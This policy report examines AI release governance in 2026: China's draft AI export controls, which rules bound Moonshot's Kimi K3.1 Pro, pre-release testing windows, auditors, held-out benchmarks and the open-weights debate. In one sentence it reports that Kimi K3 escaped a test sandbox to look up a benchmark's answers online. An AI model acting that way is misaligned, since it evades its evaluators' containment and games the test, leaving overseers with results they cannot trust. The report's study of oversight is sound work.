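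On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes and translates the official documents, sets out the draft's test for a restricted model. A model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

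- training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The ranking condition gives benchmark scores a direct legal effect, which is unusual. A developer that inflates its scores could put its own model on the restricted list, so the rule slightly weakens the incentive to exaggerate. But the draft does not specify which evaluations count as mainstream, and a model could enter or leave the top ten within weeks.

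Under China's draft, restricted models would need an export licence, and models trained on what China calls its "core data" could not be exported at all. Selling access through a website or an app would not count as an export. Publishing weights can count as one, though the ministry promises to license open-source releases automatically. The controls exclude technology that is already public, which covers people who share a model after its release but not the developer's first release.

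The full proposal was open for comment until November 15, but one part took effect on October 16, requiring companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster as saying that the two companies had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". This probably overstates what they received. Token Runner notes that registration isn't a licence, and that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed registration for some of its models.

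The published rules don't require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities before registering, or to have anyone confirm its scores. They would give the government advance notice of a release and, once the licensing rules are final, a chance to object. The strength of that check depends on whether "automatic" licensing allows officials to refuse a license.

### The rules applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro

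The table shows which rules bound Moonshot when it published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4.

| Rules | Did they bind Moonshot? | Main duties | Did anyone have to verify the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, very probably as the developer of a model with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test for serious risks, keep documentation, publish a data summary | No, but the Commission could choose to |
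| California's SB 53 | Probably not, unless training passed 10²⁶ operations | Basic facts about the model, and incident reports, if it did | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | None yet | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, not yet in force | None yet | No |
| US federal law | No rule on testing or publishing weights | None | No |
| China's draft export controls | Yes, because of the model's size | Register before releasing the weights | No |

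The EU entry depends on K3.1 Pro having systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further training as part of the same model, so K3's original training counts towards K3.1 Pro's training total. If that total fell short of 10²⁵ operations, the model's capabilities would be a strong reason to designate it as having systemic risk, since it scored about as well as the leading American models on the Artificial Analysis index. If K3.1 Pro did not have systemic risk, Moonshot would still have the ordinary duties. These would include documentation if K3.1 Pro has the same licence terms as K3.

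Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning about 3 trillion parameters, which is well over China's limit of 2 trillion. The state-affiliated account's October post named only DeepSeek and MiniMax as having registered. Moonshot published the weights almost two weeks after that post and could have registered in the meantime, so the post isn't evidence that it broke the rule.

If Moonshot had invented its score of 51.7 on SWE-Marathon, the Commission could have asked for the records, rerun the test and imposed a fine, because the EU's documentation duty covers evaluation results. But a regulator concerned with systemic risk is unlikely to investigate a 5-point lead on a coding benchmark. Laws against misleading advertising might also apply in Europe and the United States, but they are usually enforced after someone complains, and they don't require a check before release.

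Moonshot's safety claims are a more serious case. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI later found the model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Moonshot's claim and AISI's finding could both be true, because K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking with the data left in. The EU's rules required Moonshot to assess this risk and document how it addressed it, but the company could do both itself without publishing the results.

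Even if Moonshot's revenue and training compute had both exceeded the American thresholds, it would not have faced a compulsory audit before K3.1 Pro's weights became public, because Illinois's first audits would have started about fourteen months later.

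## What checks are proposed before and after weights are released?

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights, though no law required the delay, and government testers evaluated the model during that time. Most of the checks now under discussion would lengthen such a delay, guarantee that outsiders can test the model during it, or make later tests easier to trust.

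### Eleven days in July, twelve in the autumn

| Event | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot starts selling access | July 16 | October 23 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | July 27 | November 4 |
| Government testers publish results | July 23 | December 8 |

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 four days before the weights came out, which gave security teams a little warning of what K3 could do. But the assessment covered only hacking, and the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI had planned to run its usual skill tasks on K3 once the weights were public. In August, when anyone could already download the model, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

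During such a window, outsiders can test the model through the developer's service, but they can't train a harmful copy, keep their held-out tasks private, or be sure they are testing the weights the developer will publish. A developer could solve all three problems by giving testers the weights early and in confidence.

AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came out 34 days after the weights were released. According to Faisal, AISI ran the model through an API, a connection to a hosted copy, so it could in principle have started testing on launch day. The results are still useful to defenders, but they came too late to influence the release.

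Only one pre-release test is known to have changed K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot ran it in-house. Constantin reports that a version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the test's tasks, which involved exploiting real software flaws. After Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was already public, solved 85.7%.

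The cut removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3, but it lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by its own numbers it succeeded. However, outsiders can't rerun the test, and the released model still scored more than twice as high as K3.

### A fixed testing period

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants developers to share their most advanced models with a new American standards body up to 30 days before release, Clark reports in *Import AI 465*. Under the plan, the body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests related to national security. Sharing would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable.

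A proposal in Lawfare is to use the time for defence as well. Developers could volunteer models with new abilities for testing at CAISI, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could pay to help governments and companies take precautions.

The usual objection to official testing is that it is too slow for AI. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being created, according to 观察者网, a Chinese news site. The investor and White House adviser David Sacks compared Amodei's approach to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

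Cairncross's point is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law. The first model completed The Last Ones in April, and at least five had done so by late July. The point is a weaker argument against a 30-day waiting period, which would not need to change when the tests do.

Waiting can also hurt an open-weight developer less than a closed one, if the rule delays only the weights and lets the developer sell access in the meantime. But the delay still keeps other companies from serving customers the developer doesn't have the capacity for. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of K3's launch because it had run short of computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away.

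Other critics think a testing period might be too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests. It also objected that the framework did not define "severe risk". AISI published its K3.1 Pro results 46 days after launch, so a 30-day limit could well be too short for elaborate tests, although AISI may have finished long before it published.

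### Should governments test open releases?

In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on the day K3's weights came out, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

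The White House took the opposite course the following week. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the administration's voluntary vetting framework would cover leading closed models but not open-weight ones. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) gives the same account from two sources. The government had not published the framework, and Chinese media disagreed about its scope. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the state news agency's site 新华网, described the exemption as covering American open-weight models, while 观察者网 applied it to Chinese ones.

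Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That was a stronger reason for an exemption in August than in December, when AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 on its new ranges. 新华网 adds that the government might review exempt models later if their abilities improved sharply. People would probably have downloaded an open-weight model before that review.

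The exemption matters mainly before release, when only the developer can provide the model. Once a model is public, CAISI can test it without the developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government stop unsafe releases, and override state AI laws, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment and checks before deployment. In October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported further principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

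Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from more scrutiny of open models. Amodei's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this concern, since most small developers would never face the tests. The exemption wouldn't help a small company that builds a very capable model, as Moonshot did.

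American rules also have limited force over a developer in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has as much to lose as anyone. China could add a test to the registration it already requires before export.

### Private auditors under public supervision

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Hassabis also chose FINRA as a model. Such a body could accredit private auditors, set their methods and remove careless ones. More testers would also ease the capacity shortage that the Institute for Security and Technology fears at CAISI.

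But 观察者网 reports that Bessent's version would give companies a large say in safety reviews. The biggest developers could then favour tests that suit their own models or that smaller rivals can't afford. Federal oversight would limit this only if officials understood the tests well enough to overrule the industry. A Chinese open-weight developer would presumably have no seat on the board, so it would have reason to distrust the results.

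Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Axios reports that the version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. The version OpenAI endorsed didn't include these provisions.

Even the stronger version would suit open-weight models poorly. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, so a model could be released and replaced between two tests. A developer could also publish weights the day after one test and wait six months for the next. An audit of an open-weight model has to be tied to the release rather than to a fixed schedule.

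### Held-out tests and published logs

CAISI already keeps one held-out test, PortBench, for its own use. A neutral body could keep many such tests, run downloaded weights on its own machines so that no developer saw the tasks, and publish the scores. Hassabis's standards body might do this, since it would write test protocols. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 and signed by more than 200 companies, asks policymakers to invest in shared evaluation tools.

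Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from finding its faults. OpenAI's reviewers judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken, and a private test of similar quality could misrank models for years. The test's keeper could retire part of it each year and publish the retired tasks. Critics could then judge the test's quality, although the corrections would come late.

Published run logs would help readers check how a developer got its scores, as IQuestLab's transcripts did. If developers released full logs and settings with every launch, outsiders could routinely catch errors in the reported scores.

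Open weights also let outsiders check the logs. They can feed a logged conversation through the released model and measure the probability it assigns to the replies it supposedly wrote. Replies from a different or secretly improved model would usually get low probabilities. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed model's logs unless the developer provides the probabilities.

Logs can't show the runs that a developer chose to leave out. Medical researchers address the same problem by registering trials before they begin, and developers could register benchmark runs in the same way. Publishing logs may also put solutions into training data, and a log of a successful hacking test is partly a set of instructions. For sensitive tests, a developer could give the log to an auditor and publish only a cryptographic digest, which would let others detect any later change to the file.

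### Conditions set by hosting platforms

Platforms could enforce some of these rules without legislation. Hugging Face could require a developer to state its harness, budget and number of attempts before it lists a score. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could require hosts to pass a test like Moonshot's vendor verifier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of July were all Chinese and open-weight, so a single marketplace can influence developers whom American law barely reaches.

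A strict platform would risk losing popular models to a lenient one. Many platforms also have little interest in being strict. Hugging Face and Databricks both signed the July letter, which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Disclosure rules would probably still work, because filling in a form takes a developer little effort and a prominent listing is valuable.

Platform rules would do much less to prevent misuse. If Hugging Face refused to host a dangerous model, the developer could post it elsewhere, and an attacker needs only one copy. A refusal might reduce casual use and delay the spread of versions with their safeguards removed, but it wouldn't stop a determined group.

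### Who can be trusted to judge?

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, so Chinese developers have reason to question its neutrality. Its evaluations of their models have also gone beyond ability and safety. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which many buyers would want to know. CAISI also included information about market share, noting that people had downloaded the model only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 in the first month.

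Politics makes CAISI's position harder. Axios reports that Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones when the administration hadn't settled what those standards were. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If CAISI supplied the evidence for such a campaign, even a fair test would look partisan.

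A national bias could push the scores either way. A government that wanted to reassure investors would make Chinese models look weak, while one that wanted tighter chip controls would make them look dangerous. CAISI gave some protection against both by reproducing DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores and by choosing its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance. Britain's part in the K3 test helps a little, but Britain is a close US ally, so agreement from a Chinese institute would be much more persuasive.

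Private evaluators have different conflicts of interest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about gpt-oss. Arena, whose rankings developers often quote, signed the July letter, as did Scale, which publishes benchmarks and sells data to AI companies. Interconnects AI, whose newsletter published Brand and Lambert's criticism of CAISI's harness, also signed. This makes these organisations parties to the argument about open weights, though it doesn't show that anyone altered a score.

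Rival developers have the most obvious interest. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing stock market listings whose valuations depend on advanced AI remaining scarce. This is a reason to check their tests of competing models against tests run by others, but Amodei's argument for testing can still be judged on its merits.

Releasing weights makes independent evaluation easier because the developer can no longer punish a harsh report by withdrawing access. Evaluators still have to cover the cost of testing, but this is modest for many tests. Several teams with different funders can therefore test the same weights, and readers can check whether the results agree instead of having to decide which team is honest. Before release, the developer controls access and can attach conditions, as OpenAI did with METR, so pre-release testing needs a legal right of access much more than later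 testing does.

### The dispute over openness

The first argument for open weights is privacy. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending anything to the developer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses. The developer also can't change or withdraw a model that customers rely on. This matters because the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, and no government could have taken a downloaded model away from them.

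Researchers need to study and modify models freely, which closed models rarely allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Open models also add competition. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. The signatories of Microsoft's letter add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that attackers or faults can compromise those models without outsiders noticing.

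However, a release can't be undone. The signatories admit this, writing that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many researchers examining a model will find and fix more problems. Amodei doubts both claims and fears that a very capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

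James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that models of unknown origin might "phone home" with users' data. A file of weights can't send data anywhere by itself, and running the model without an internet connection removes that danger. An agent with a browser could leak data, so Landay's advice to be cautious is sensible there.

The two camps are closer than the argument suggests, since Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and the signatories favour rigorous evaluation. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI warned policymakers about powerful open models in July but later signed the letter. Anthropic did not sign it.

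The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to settle whether a model is dangerous before release. Waiting for harm is tolerable with a closed model, because the developer can change it afterwards. With open weights, the first demonstrated harm may come after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled. But requiring developers to prove their models safe could block every release, since no test can rule out a better attack later. A workable rule would need a measured level of ability above which the weights stay private, and neither Amodei nor the signatories propose such a level.

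### Using the lag to prepare

Some people would put more effort into defence than into restricting releases. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has similar tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. Mishcon de Reya argues that institutions must adapt to powerful AI being widely available.

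Defence has the advantage of working against models from any country, including those whose developers ignore every rule. It also combines well with a testing period. If the lag is four to seven months, holding back the weights for another 30 days would give defenders roughly 14% to 25% more time, even if the tests found nothing.

The preparation time helps only people who can use the closed models. The American order on Mythos probably took some of that time away from defenders abroad. Many smaller organisations also lack the staff to fix their systems within months. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus would take years, the same lag would be far too short in biology.
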